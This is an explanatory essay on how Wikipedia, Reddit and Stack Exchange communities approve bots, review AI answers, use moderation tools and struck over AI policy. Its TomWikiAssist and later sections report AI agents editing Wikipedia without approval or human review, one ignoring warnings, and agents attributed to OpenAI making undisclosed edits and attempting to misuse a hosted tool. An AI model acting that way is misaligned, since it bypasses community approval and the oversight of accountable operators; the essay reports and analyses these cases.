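English Wikipedia now requires approval for large-scale automated creation of articles. The policy sets no exact threshold, but nobody opposed a suggestion of "anything more than 25 or 50". Since a request for comment in 2022, most mass-created articles have also needed at least one independent source that covers the subject in depth, so an operator can't create thousands of articles from just a list of place names.

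### Do approved bots fight each other?

*Even Good Bots Fight*, a widely reported 2017 study by Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, suggested that Wikipedia's control over its bots was much weaker than it looked. The researchers analysed edits to 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010, looking for reverts, in which one account undoes another's edit by restoring a page to an exact earlier version. Over the decade, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human reverted other humans three times. The researchers concluded that bots designed to help could undo each other's edits for years, and attributed this partly to the lack of a formal way for bot owners to coordinate.

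Geiger and Halfaker doubted this because they had studied Wikipedia's bots for years and never seen conflict on that scale. They built a new dataset from the Wikimedia Foundation's public edit records. It covered seven languages from 2001 to 2016 and contained 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another. They also searched more widely for bot accounts, since many do not have "bot" in their names, and found 6,522.

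The researchers reasoned that two bots in a real fight would undo each other's edits quickly and repeatedly. But in English Wikipedia's articles, the median time before one bot undid another's edit was 138 days. About 93% of the reverts were one-offs, in which the same two bots never reverted each other again on that page.

Geiger and Halfaker then read individual cases to find out what the bots had been doing. When they recognised a type of routine work, they wrote a rule to find similar cases from the edit summaries and tested it by checking a random sample by hand. They concluded that the overwhelming majority of the supposed fights were ordinary maintenance.

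Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days in March 2013. This was a well-planned clean-up, though the 2017 study's method would count it as the biggest bot war ever recorded. Wikipedia articles used to contain hidden lists of links to the same article in other languages, which bots kept up to date. Once a shared database called Wikidata held the links, the lists were redundant, and Addbot removed them. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, had filed a request on February 14, the account's 32nd, and the approvals group discussed and approved it within two days. Shoreland also got permission from other language editions and kept a public page that showed where the bot would run.

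The reanalysis is more convincing because it takes into account what the edits did. The average of 105 reverts is also less alarming given that a busy bot may make hundreds of thousands of edits. But the two studies cover different years. In English Wikipedia's articles, reverts between bots rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, the year of Addbot's clean-up, so totals that include 2013 will look more peaceful than those for the earlier decade. The median delay in 2008 was only 26 days, which is slow for a fight between two programs but short enough that the early years may have had more real conflict.

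Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which may have made the pair more inclined to defend Wikipedia's system, but they published their data and code for others to check. Their finding is good evidence that approved bots rarely work against each other. It doesn't show that the bots' edits were correct, since bots can leave each other's mistakes uncorrected.

### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several articles, including one on Long Bets, a website for wagers about the distant future, and others on two methods of controlling AI systems. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the Long Bets article was a competent summary that could have passed a casual review. But volunteers check every new Wikipedia article, and on March 6 they flagged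 the writing as AI-generated.

ForkLog reports that the editor SecretSpectre was the first to notice, and that the account admitted to being an AI when contacted. It was an agent built with Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its own. A notice soon appeared on its user page stating that an AI agent ran the account. Ilyas Lebleu, who later that month proposed English Wikipedia's ban on AI-written articles, blocked the account for running as a bot without approval.

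Nobody had filed a request for approval, which was enough to justify a block, so Lebleu did not have to show that anything in the articles was false. This is a great advantage of prior approval, because with an ordinary editor, volunteers might have had to check each citation first.

A few days later Lebleu asked on the account's discussion page what the agent had been for. The agent replied at length and named its operator. It then posted a complaint that, among other things, one editor had called it a "clanker", an insulting word for a robot, and that editors had asked who ran it. An administrator afterwards removed its access to the discussion page too.

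In *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), a post on its own blog, the agent calls the block "Fair" but complains that editors barely mentioned its edits and kept asking who was behind them. In a blog passage quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the agent claims that its edits cited verifiable sources. Wiki Education's checks had shown that text citing a real source can still be inaccurate.

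The editors had good reason to ask about the operator. According to the blog post, the operator had set only a general direction, and the agent chose the articles and published its edits without anyone reviewing them. This is weak evidence, because it is a language model's explanation of its own behaviour. The bot policy requires a responsible operator so that volunteers can question someone who is able to change what the program does.

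The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent. He told 404 Media that Wikipedia was missing important material and that the agent could probably do a decent job of adding it, Gizmodo reported. In a later interview with Nieman Lab, he accused Wikipedia's community of burying its head in the sand, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*.

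Jacobs was probably right that Wikipedia lacked useful articles on these subjects. An approval request would have let editors test how well the agent wrote on a few drafts. However, they would almost certainly have refused the request because of the November 2025 guideline against new AI-written articles and the bot policy's limits on work that depends on context. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales confirmed in June that the site did not trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

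People who are sure they will be refused have little reason to ask for approval, and an agent that discloses that it is an AI gets blocked sooner than one that does not. Editors could encourage disclosure by approving agents for modest tasks, such as listing citations that seem not to support the text and leaving the decision to a person.

### Agents that do not identify themselves

Editors had been discussing AI agents since mid-February, and TomWikiAssist gave them an actual case to discuss. Some argued that the existing rules were enough, because the bot policy also covers "bot-like editing". That rule applies to large numbers of careless edits, whether a person or a program made them. Others replied that an agent can edit as slowly as a person, so speed and volume may not reveal it.

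On March 19 editors reported a second suspected agent, an account called HermeneuticMind that was adding AI-generated text to various articles and ignoring warnings. They blocked it as well. According to The Wikipedian, neither account was hard to catch. But, as on r/changemyview, volunteers know only about the accounts that were exposed.

A larger case became public on October 5, when the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found activity by agents it believed OpenAI had run. The agents had made undisclosed and unapproved edits, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*. They had also tried and failed to misuse a note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts, and their heavy traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation as saying that the edits were not on pages general readers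 see, and that almost all of them were tests.

The activity seems to have done little harm to the encyclopedia, but the Foundation's staff uncovered it only through a special investigation, and the Foundation was concerned about how much effort that took. It called for AI companies to run their systems so that website owners can easily identify them and choose how they interact with a site. Volunteers can't achieve this with a bot policy, because it depends on the companies.

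Prior approval can't keep out an agent whose operator never asks for it. But it makes such an agent easier to deal with once someone finds it, because running it without approval was already a violation. It also gives companies and researchers who care about their reputation a clear rule to follow. And if honest operators label their bots, volunteers can spend more of their time on accounts they know nothing about.

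### What a trial shows about an agent

Even when an operator is completely open, a short trial reveals less about an agent than about a traditional bot. Addbot did the same thing on every page, so a few dozen correct edits were strong evidence about the next few thousand. An agent that chooses its own subjects may do well on Long Bets during the trial and then make mistakes on a different subject, such as beta blockers.

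Suppose that the approvals group lets an agent make 50 edits and approves it only if all of them are good. If each edit has the same independent chance *p* of being bad, the agent passes with probability (1 − *p*)⁵⁰:

| Share of edits that are bad | Chance of passing the trial | Bad edits in the next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 10 |
| 1% | 61% | 100 |
| 5% | 8% | 500 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1,000 |

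The trial would catch most agents that are wrong one time in twenty, but an agent that is wrong one time in a hundred would probably pass. That error rate means about 100 mistakes in 10,000 edits, which may be tolerable for a bot that tidies links but could be disastrous for one that gives advice about medicines.

The calculation is also generous, because it assumes that reviewers recognise every bad edit and that the agent stays the same. If the operator switches to a new model or rewrites the instructions, the trial tested a system that is no longer running. A community that approves agents should therefore treat a change of model like a new task and require another trial. It could also keep checking a random sample of edits after approval, because Wikipedia's bot flag makes those edits less visible.

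### What other communities could copy

Approving bots for narrow tasks would be the easiest practice for subreddits and Stack Exchange sites to copy. A medical forum, for instance, might want a bot that replies to any post about stopping a beta blocker with a link to the drug's official leaflet. A pharmacist among its moderators could read the bot's first 50 replies, check that it had picked the right leaflets, and tell the operator what to fix. This saves a lot of work because one decision covers many actions. For example, a two-day discussion was enough to authorise Addbot's removal of more than 146,000 contributions.

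Wikipedia keeps every version of an article in a public history, so editors can see exactly what a bot changed and restore the earlier text. On a health forum, moderators can delete a bot's dangerous reply, but a patient may already have followed it. The forum therefore has more reason than Wikipedia to hold back an agent's replies until someone has read them, at least during the agent's trial.

A community can also insist on an accountable operator more easily when it controls the rules. Reddit itself sets the registration rule for agents, and meeting that rule is not the same as persuading a medical forum that an agent is safe. A subreddit's moderators could add a rule that operators must ask them first, and could ban any account that broke it. The ban would apply only in their own forum, so the same agent could go on giving the same advice elsewhere on the site.

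Some communities may prefer to allow no agents. Discourse, a company that makes forum software, tells AI systems and bots never to create accounts or post on its own discussion site. In a thread called *Discourse integration with Openclaw bot*, the developer of a tool that connects agents to such forums was asked to confirm that the tool made agents read and respect a site's rules first. A total ban spares volunteers from examining requests, but it rules out the leaflet bot and depends as much as an approval process does on operators' willingness to comply.

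Volunteers' power to refuse a bot also depends on the platform owner's interests. The Wikimedia Foundation sells no advertising, so it loses no revenue when volunteers turn a bot away. It also investigated the agents it attributed to OpenAI and published a list of their edits. A commercial host might do the same for agents that spam its users or drive them away, but it has much less reason to let volunteers refuse an agent that it runs itself or that a paying partner supplies. It could exempt such agents from approval, as Wikipedia's policy exempts the work of its software developers.

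## What reviewers can see, and the tools they need

Volunteers can check an approved bot's edits on Wikipedia because each article's public history records them. An AI answer written for a single search leaves no public record, though the company whose software wrote it may keep a copy. If an answer about beta-blockers appears only on a patient's screen, a pharmacist will not see it unless the patient shares it.

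Retyping the patient's question is a poor substitute. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and its answer may also depend on the patient's earlier questions or on which posts the search happens to find. The pharmacist could get a safe answer and wrongly conclude that the system was fine.

Someone noticed the kratom advice in 2025 because Reddit's app was suggesting it on a public thread. Reddit then removed such suggestions from those pages, which protected readers but made any remaining bad answers harder for moderators to find.

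### What a company would have to share

To review answers like these, moderators would need six things from the host company:

1. A log of questions and answers, with names and other private details removed.
2. Samples sorted by topic, so that a pharmacist can read answers about medicines and leave houseplants to someone else.
3. The sources behind each answer. If the AI repeated a bad post, a moderator can deal with the post, but if it made the claim up, removing posts won't help.
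4. The version of the model that wrote the answer, so that reviewers know whether an old mistake still matters.
5. A way to report one particular answer, ideally by a reference number, because staff who type in the question again may get different text.
6. Notice of what the company fixed, so that reviewers know when to check again.

Companies already provide a little of this. Reddit Answers and Stack Overflow's AI Assist both link to the posts they draw on.

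The log is the hardest item to share safely, because people can reveal who they are without giving their names. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names, and reporters at *The New York Times* identified one woman from what she had searched for. A patient who mentions a rare disease and a small town is as easy to find. A safer option would be to let a few trusted moderators read the log on the company's system, under a confidentiality agreement. Stack Exchange's elected moderators already handle some private data on those terms. But other members could not check the reviewers' work.

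### How many answers reviewers would have to read

If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers read answers picked at random, the chance that *n* answers are all harmless is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Reviewers have to read 2,995 answers for that chance to reach 95%, which takes about 100 hours at two minutes per answer.

They would still know little about how common harmful answers were. On average they would find three, and that count is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 340. Reviewers also overlook some harmful answers. If they recognised only 60% of them, they would need to read about 5,000 answers, which would take 166 hours.

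Reviewers have much less to read if they start with the risky topics. Suppose that 5% of answers are about medicines, overdoses and similar subjects, and that these include 80% of the harmful ones. If 100 out of 100,000 answers were harmful, the 5,000 on risky topics would include 80 of them.

| Answers that reviewers sample | Harmful share | Answers to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Hours at two minutes each |
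|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 |
| Risky topics only | 1 in 63 | 186 | 6 |
| All other topics | 1 in 4,750 | about 14,200 | 474 |

Focusing on risky topics saves time only if reviewers choose the right ones. Reviewers who read only answers about medicines would miss dangerous advice on rewiring a lamp. A team with ten hours a month could read 200 answers on risky topics and 100 picked at random from all topics. Each month, it would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer among the 200 on risky topics. Over a year, it would have about a 70% chance of seeing at least one among the random answers.

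Sampling can uncover a type of mistake, but it does not protect an individual patient, because almost all answers go unread. If the pharmacist finds an answer that tells someone to stop a beta blocker suddenly, the company can search its log for similar answers and change the system. She can then read a new sample.

### How software and volunteers share the work

Volunteers can't read everything members post, so they use software to narrow down what they need to review. The tools differ mainly in how much they leave for a person to decide.

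| Tool | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| ClueBot NG (Wikipedia) | Undoes edits that are very likely to be vandalism | Set its limit on mistakes and restore good edits |
| ORES (Wikipedia) | Scores edits so that other tools can highlight suspicious ones | Decide whether to undo them |
| Edit filters (Wikipedia) | Test each edit against set conditions, then log it, warn the editor or block the edit | Write the conditions and check the log |
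| LLM Paste Check (Wikipedia) | Warns people who paste text with a chatbot's hidden data in it | Decide whether to use their text |
| SmokeDetector (Stack Exchange) | Looks for spam in new posts and reports it | Confirm the reports and flag the spam |
| Post Guidance (Reddit) | Checks drafts against a community's rules | Write the rules and correct their own drafts |
| Rules Hub (Reddit) | Judges whether a post breaks the intent of a rule | Choose the rules and what happens to a suspect post |

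These tools all check what people or bots contribute, but none shows moderators the answers that a platform-run AI feature writes for individual readers.

ClueBot NG leaves the least for people to do. It learned from edits that humans had already sorted into vandalism and good edits, and it gives each new edit a score. Its operators decide how high the score must be before the bot undoes the edit. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism when it is allowed to undo at most 0.1% of good edits, and it caught about 55% under an earlier limit of 0.25%.

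If 500 of 10,000 edits are vandalism, the bot would undo 275 of them under the looser limit, along with up to 24 good edits. Under the stricter limit, it would undo 200 of them and up to 10 good edits. The stricter limit therefore spares about 14 good edits but leaves people another 75 cases of vandalism to find.

Programming skill cannot settle whether that is a good trade. Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) records volunteers discussing it openly during the bot's trial. One editor posted examples of well-meant edits that the bot had undone. Crispy1989 replied that some mistakes were essentially inevitable, and that people generally considered the 0.25% limit acceptable in exchange for removing more than half of all vandalism.

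A medical forum might reasonably choose a much looser limit on false alarms for advice on stopping medicines, because missing a dangerous post could do far more harm than missing an insult in an encyclopedia. It could reduce the harm from false alarms by having the software hold suspect posts for a moderator instead of deleting them.

Wikipedia's newer tools look for AI text. An edit filter introduced on December 5, 2025 checks for signs of AI-generated writing. Another, introduced on September 16, 2026, checks for citations that may have come from a chatbot. The LLM Paste Check runs before the person publishes anything. English Wikipedia turned it on by default on September 24, 2026, and the other language editions followed on October 8.

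Hidden data in text copied from a chatbot is better evidence of chatbot use than writing style, but someone who retypes the answer leaves none behind. A check for this data may also warn an editor who used a chatbot only for basic copyediting, which English Wikipedia permits, so a warning is more suitable than an automatic block.

SmokeDetector is unusual because a group of Stack Exchange users, called Charcoal, runs it. The program scans new posts across the network for patterns typical of spam, such as certain phone numbers and web addresses, and reports suspicious posts in a chat room. People there mark each report as right or wrong, which helps the group improve the patterns. The program also flags the most obvious spam from the accounts of volunteers who have agreed to this, but other users normally have to flag the post too before it disappears. Charcoal can change a pattern without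 asking the company, but the program needs the company's data to run.

### How a flag changes what people do

ORES gave each Wikipedia edit a score from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that the edit was damaging. Engineers usually choose the training data for such a system, build the models, audit the predictions and design the tools that act on them. Halfaker and Geiger (2019) explain that they separated these activities so that more people could take part. The volunteers who labelled edits for training could not see who had made them. The Wikimedia Foundation has since moved its models to a newer service.

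Wikipedia's list of recent changes used the scores to mark edits in different colours as "maybe", "likely" or "very likely" damaging. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, measured the marks' effect on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. They compared edits scoring just above a cut-off with edits scoring just below it. These edits should be about equally good, but only those above the cut-off got the mark, so any jump at the cut-off in how often editors undid them was probably due to the mark.

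At the "maybe" cut-off, the share of edits that editors undid jumped from about 6% for unmarked edits to 17% for marked ones. At the "likely" cut-off, it jumped from about 25% to 47%.

The marks also changed whose edits were undone. Wikipedia's editors tend to be suspicious of people who edit without an account or whose account has no user page (a profile), which is often a sign of a newcomer.

| Author of the edit | Cut-off | Undone without the mark | Undone with the mark |
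|---|---|---|---|
| No account | Likely | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Account | Likely | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Account but no user page | Maybe | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Account and user page | Maybe | 4.0% | 7.4% |

At the "likely" cut-off, the mark reduced the gap between people with and without accounts from 18 percentage points to about 6 by drawing attention to bad edits by account holders, without reducing scrutiny of anyone else. The mark made things worse for registered newcomers. At the "maybe" cut-off, the gap between people without a user page and those with one grew from less than 2 points to almost 11.

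The researchers also counted how often a third editor restored an edit that someone had undone, which suggests that undoing it had been a mistake. For people without accounts, this rate fell from 3.1% to 2.8% at the "likely" cut-off, but the researchers found no clear change for people without a user page. The small improvement is weak evidence that the marks made editors more accurate, because the third editor may have seen the same mark and trusted it. Leijie Wang and Haiyi Zhu later replicated much of the study and found that the effects may differ between Wikipedia communities, as TeBlunthuis and colleagues reported.

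The study's most useful lesson for overseeing AI is that editors treated almost identical edits very differently because one was marked with a coloured dot. If software marked suspicious AI answers on a medical forum, the forum's moderators would probably read the unmarked ones much less carefully. They could guard against this by reading a random sample of answers with the marks hidden.

### Checking a post before anyone sees it

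Reddit's Post Guidance checks a draft while the author is writing it. In r/AskReddit, for example, every title must end with a question mark, and the tool can block a post until its title has one. Moderators write the rules as text patterns and choose whether each rule blocks the post, shows a message or does both.

*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a 63-day randomized test of the tool on 97,616 people who started writing posts in 33 subreddits. People who encountered the tool submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours. Other users reported their posts 9.4% less often, and Automoderator removed 34.9% fewer of them. Their posts also received more comments and upvotes.

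This is strong evidence that the tool reduced the number of posts waiting for review. The amount of time it saved moderators is less clear, because the number of posts they removed themselves did not change significantly. Two of the four researchers worked at Reddit during the study. The subreddits had also volunteered, so their moderators may have been unusually keen to write good rules. The benefits were similar for newcomers and long-standing members, unlike the effects of Wikipedia's marks. One reason may be that the tool shows people what is wrong while they can still fix it.

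Text patterns can catch a missing question mark more easily than bad medical advice, but a medical forum could have the tool look for a beta blocker's name near the word "stop" and ask the writer to link to the drug's official leaflet. PiunikaWeb reported that in March 2026 Reddit extended the tool to check links and the titles of image posts.

### Rules Hub and what communities value

Rules Hub can catch wording that no text pattern covers, and moderators choose whether it flags a suspect post, holds it for approval or removes it. Holding seems best for a post that advises stopping a beta blocker, since patients would not see it and a pharmacist could still overrule the AI.

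Reddit tried the tool in about 700 communities before offering it more widely in August 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, warned that false positives could increase as moderators stop assessing posts directly. According to Horne, Reddit said the tool was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. The Next Web reported that Reddit also promised not to change any community's existing enforcement until it had tested replacements with moderators.

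That promise did not cover communities without an existing setup. In September Reddit announced that new communities, and older ones that had never used Automoderator, would not be able to use it to remove, hold or approve posts. Rules Hub and a tool called Automations would become the default there. Some moderators replied that this would lead to more bans.

Testing a rule on old posts is a valuable safeguard, but it works poorly for rare dangers. Suppose a forum's old posts include only two that told someone to stop a beta blocker suddenly. An AI that catches 70% of such posts would catch both about half the time, so catching both would be weak evidence that the AI is reliable. The pharmacist could make the test much better by writing 50 examples, some dangerous and some safe but similarly worded. When the AI disagrees with an old decision, she would also have to consider whether the moderator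 was wrong, since moderators often disagree with each other.

Communities also have unwritten preferences. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could recognise comments that a community valued, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, including r/science and r/AskHistorians. Half ranked in the top 5% of their subreddit by votes, and half ranked below the 70th percentile.

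The best result from a general-purpose language model was 0.62, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. GPT-4o achieved this when given a description of the subreddit and the preceding comment. Much smaller models did better after the researchers trained them on a community's comments, with the best scoring 0.74. Without extra guidance, the general-purpose models rejected more than 80% of the comments that communities had valued. These models often missed in-jokes, casual humour and personal experience.

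This 80% figure probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers asked the models whether each comment was in the top 5%, but half of the comments in the test were. A model that took the question literally would answer no most of the time. The models were also much weaker than the best models of 2026, and the comments dated from 2016 and 2017.

Votes are also an imperfect measure of what a community values. AskHistorians' moderators remove jokes and short replies however many votes they get, and a model that learned from votes might favour them. Rules Hub has the easier task of applying a written rule. But the trained models' advantage suggests a tool could learn from a community's past decisions a lot that its moderators would struggle to put into words.

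### When rules become instructions for an AI

Some researchers worry that moderators may learn less when a tool like Rules Hub works well. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that volunteers gain much of their expertise by applying rules to real cases. A pharmacist who reads 50 borderline posts a month may notice that people have started asking about a new drug, and can then change the rule. If an AI settles those cases, she may never see them, and the rules may stop keeping up with the community.

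Neumann and colleagues also expect moderators to reword their rules so that an AI will interpret them correctly. Some may keep these instructions secret to stop people from getting around them, but then members would no longer know the exact rule. Even a well-written instruction may not work, because the model's developer and the host company can give the model instructions that take priority. If either told the model not to judge medical claims, the pharmacist's rule about beta blockers might have little effect.

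One argument for automation is that volunteers could not manage their queues without it. Software does most of the removing on Reddit, but moderators still take down millions of posts and comments by hand. Moderators wrote Automoderator's rules for a machine, in patterns that many members could not read. A plain-language rule is easier for members to understand and dispute, if the moderators publish it.

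Neumann and colleagues argue that moderators could lose skill, but they don't measure whether this happens. The concern is plausible, and a community can address it with little effort. Each week, its moderators could judge 50 random posts, including some the AI had left alone, without seeing the AI's decisions. At two minutes per post, this would take less than two hours. The moderators would stay in practice and get a rough idea of how often the AI was wrong. If they disagreed with it on five of the 50 posts, the true rate of disagreement would probably be between 3% and 22%, and a few more weeks of judging would narrow that range.

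The paper concludes that AI should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation, because a language model can't take responsibility for what it does. By that standard, Rules Hub is acceptable when it sends posts to the queue but not when it removes them by itself. The standard seems too strict for obvious spam, which software has removed for years with little harm. It is more convincing for medical advice, where the AI could remove a correct warning and leave only the dangerous answer that the warning was meant to counter.

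### Dependence on the company's data

Every tool that volunteers build themselves needs data from the platform. On September 30, 2026, Reddit announced that on November 13 it would stop supporting RSS feeds, which let people follow new posts without visiting the site. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* that the company blamed large-scale scraping (automated copying) and other abuse. Moderators who used the feeds for alerts about their own communities could switch to an app that sends alerts to Discord, a chat service. Reddit told users that "there is no replacement" for the feeds of any other communities.

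Reddit's AI search can repeat bad advice from any community, so a pharmacist who wants to know where such advice is spreading has to watch forums that she doesn't moderate. The Discord app doesn't cover those forums. In reply to the announcement, one moderator said RSS was their only way of finding out about posts in certain communities.

Reddit is also closing its public API, the connection that lets outside programs read the site and act on it. Its decision to charge for that access set off a large protest in 2023. Reddit planned to stop accepting new requests for access on October 31, 2026, to begin cutting off unregistered apps on January 12, 2027, and to end public access in March. *Reddit ends support for RSS feeds* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes both changes as attempts to protect Reddit's data from AI scrapers.

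Developers can move their programs to Reddit's Developer Platform, and more than 14,000 apps and bots had registered to do so by the end of September. Reddit is paying $1,000 for each eligible app or bot that completes the move, but its $1 million fund covers only 1,000 of them. A volunteer who maintains a small moderation bot may therefore have to rebuild it without pay or abandon it. Bots that move will run on a system where Reddit decides what data they can read.

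Outside researchers also depend on platforms for data. TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied Wikipedia's marks using records that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes, so anyone can check their results against the same records. The Post Guidance experiment used Reddit's internal logs of what people did, including drafts they never posted. Researchers could not have run it without Reddit's cooperation, and without that cooperation they would also struggle to find out how often Reddit Answers gives dangerous advice.

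Reddit has a legitimate reason to stop AI companies from copying the whole site without paying, but reviewers need far less data than scrapers. The team with ten hours a month would read only 300 answers. Reddit could give registered moderators a limited feed of public posts from other communities and a small sample of AI answers on their subject, without releasing enough text to be much use for training a model.

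## What moderator strikes have won and lost

A company can take back any access it gives its moderators. Suppose Reddit built the switch that medical moderators asked for in 2025, and the pharmacist used it to turn off AI answers in her forum. She would keep that power only while Reddit expected to lose more by removing the switch than by keeping it. Volunteers have few legal rights against a platform's owner, so their main threat is to stop working.

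A strike can protect moderators for years by making managers expect another, but it can also teach the company how to defeat the next one. Suppose, using invented figures, that removing the switch would earn Reddit $10 million in search advertising and a strike would cost it $30 million. If Reddit's managers saw a 25% chance of a strike, they would expect to lose $7.5 million and would remove the switch. If an earlier strike had raised their estimate to 50%, they would expect to lose $15 million and would leave it alone. But if they had also learned to replace strikers quickly, so that a strike cost only $15 million, the expected loss would fall back to $7.5 million and they would remove the switch.

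### Exit, voice and loyalty

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers and members can leave, which he called exit, or complain to the people in charge, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more willing to complain. Hirschman placed strikes on the border between voice and exit, since strikers withdraw their work but usually mean to come back.

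Online, leaving a community and complaining are both easy but often have little effect. Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, point out that anyone can leave a community with one click, but that leaving a whole platform is hard when everyone else is still there. Someone who quits one subreddit in disgust and joins another is still using Reddit. The company can also ignore complaints.

Frey and Schneider distinguish affective voice, which people use to try to persuade or shame those in power, from effective voice, which has a binding result reached by a process that everyone can see. They compare the first to a debate and the second to a vote.

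In 2025, Reddit's medical moderators had only affective voice, because they complained about Reddit Answers but had to wait for staff to decide. They would have had effective voice if a vote by a forum's moderators had obliged Reddit to switch the feature off. A binding mechanism is anything that creates such an obligation, like a contract, code or a fixed procedure. A strike can force a company to change one decision, but it produces effective voice only if the settlement obliges the company to heed moderators the next time.

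### The moderator whom Stack Exchange removed in 2019

Stack Exchange's moderators nearly went on strike three years before their eventual strike. On September 27, 2019, the company removed Monica Cellio, a well-known volunteer, from her moderator posts. Wu and colleagues report that the company gave no warning and that its reasons were unclear. A few days later, an employee told a reporter from the technology news site *The Register* that Cellio had violated the code of conduct.

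Several moderators resigned, including George Stocker, a long-serving moderator of Stack Overflow (Dice, 2019). He wrote that the company had "forgotten how to lead, how to persuade, and how to talk with the community", and that it decided on its own when to review or remove moderators.

The company's chief technology officer apologised in October, and in December the company reached a legal agreement with Cellio that essentially barred both sides from discussing the matter. According to *Why I’m signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (2023), an essay by a former employee, some moderators prepared to strike in February 2020 but called it off when Teresa Dietrich, the newly hired head of product and community, announced steps towards reconciliation ten days later. The two sides also agreed on policy changes meant to prevent more mass resignations.

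In the former employee's view, trust slowly returned over the next three years. Then Dietrich, the executive who had repaired the relationship, left in April 2023, and in May the company laid off about 10% of its staff. Its chief executive announced that about 10% of the company was now working on generative AI, at a time when moderators were removing AI-generated content from the site.

### Two versions of one policy

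On May 29, 2023, Stack Exchange sent its moderators a private policy on AI-written posts. It published a different version the next day.

In public, the company asked moderators to apply a "very strict standard of evidence" before suspending someone for posting AI text. A reader could have concluded that moderators were still free to delete AI answers and only had to be more careful about suspensions. According to the strikers' open letter, the company privately barred moderators from removing answers for being AI-written, except in very narrow circumstances, and told them to decline other users' reports of such answers. The company had forbidden moderators to share the details, so they could not explain publicly what was wrong with its announcement.

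IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* quotes Mithical, a moderator who helped write the open letter, as saying that the company's private policy did not reverse Stack Overflow's ban on AI answers but forbade moderators to enforce it in almost all cases.

### Who stopped work

Moderators began planning a strike on June 1 in a private Discord channel, outside the company's control. They published the open letter on June 5, using software built for the protest letters of 2019.

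By June 9 more than 1,100 people had signed, including over 100 of the network's 538 moderators. Some former employees also signed. Ordinary users stopped asking, answering and voting. Volunteer groups that closed bad questions and ran helpful bots joined in, and Charcoal switched off its spam finder, SmokeDetector.

Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice-president of community, told IT Brew that the protest involved a "small number of moderators (22%)". That is about 118 people. Mithical replied that the signatories included most, if not all, of the busiest moderation teams.

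The 22% figure is a poor guide to how much work stopped. If the busiest fifth of moderators handled 70% of the reports, their absence would affect far more than a fifth of the work. Some people also stopped work without signing the letter. On the mathematics site, where not every moderator signed, none did any significant moderating for the first four weeks.

### What the strike did to the sites

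After those four weeks, more than 500 reports were waiting for a moderator on the mathematics site, and one of its moderators had never seen so many. Mithical told IT Brew that spam often stayed up for half an hour or more across the network. When the strike ended, a user commenting on Stack Exchange's new AI policy recalled a noticeable rise in spam and said SmokeDetector normally kept it down. A striker warned others that new reports would take a long time to handle because of the backlog.

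One member of the mathematics site had seen no sign of the strike outside the discussion pages and wondered whether the site needed volunteer moderators at all. Most readers may have had the same experience. A moderator told Wu and colleagues that a small site can go without moderators for a few days, but that on Stack Overflow the queues fill immediately.

Most of this evidence comes from people who supported the strike, and it consists of single observations. Nobody seems to have measured whether the answers got worse. A researcher could compare how long spam survived before and after June 5 on sites where moderators stopped work and sites where they did not. That comparison would still miss part of the effect, because every site was less protected without SmokeDetector.

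The strike helped persuade the company that some of its internal estimates were wrong. Its negotiators conceded this during the talks, citing their experience on the network since June, but said the estimates were not as wrong as the moderators believed. Staff had been handling a few reports themselves, which may have taught them more than months of complaints.

### How the two sides reached an agreement

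The company asked the strikers to choose three representatives, and they elected Mithical, Cody Gray and another moderator known as Makyen. Three employees, including Beaudette, negotiated for the company. The two sides met on a private Discord server, with one administrator from each so that neither controlled it.

The talks revealed a misunderstanding. Moderators had been telling suspended users to appeal to the company, assuming that staff would ask the moderators to explain doubtful decisions. But the company believed that volunteers did not want to justify themselves, so its internal guidance was that staff should almost never contact a moderator about an individual decision. Although the company had worried about wrongful suspensions, staff generally let the decisions stand.

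The negotiators announced their agreement on August 2, and the organisers ended the strike on August 7. In polls on Discord, moderators voted 50 to 0 to end it and the wider community voted 130 to 7.

| What the strikers wanted | What the company agreed to | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to act on AI-written posts | One strong sign of AI use, or several weaker ones, is enough | Staff must approve each sign |
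| Publication of the private AI policy | The company published it | Some enforcement details can still be secret |
| Continued free access to the sites' data | Free access for individual users for the foreseeable future | Companies may face other terms |
| A say in new policies | Moderators get at least seven business days to comment on binding policies | They have no veto |
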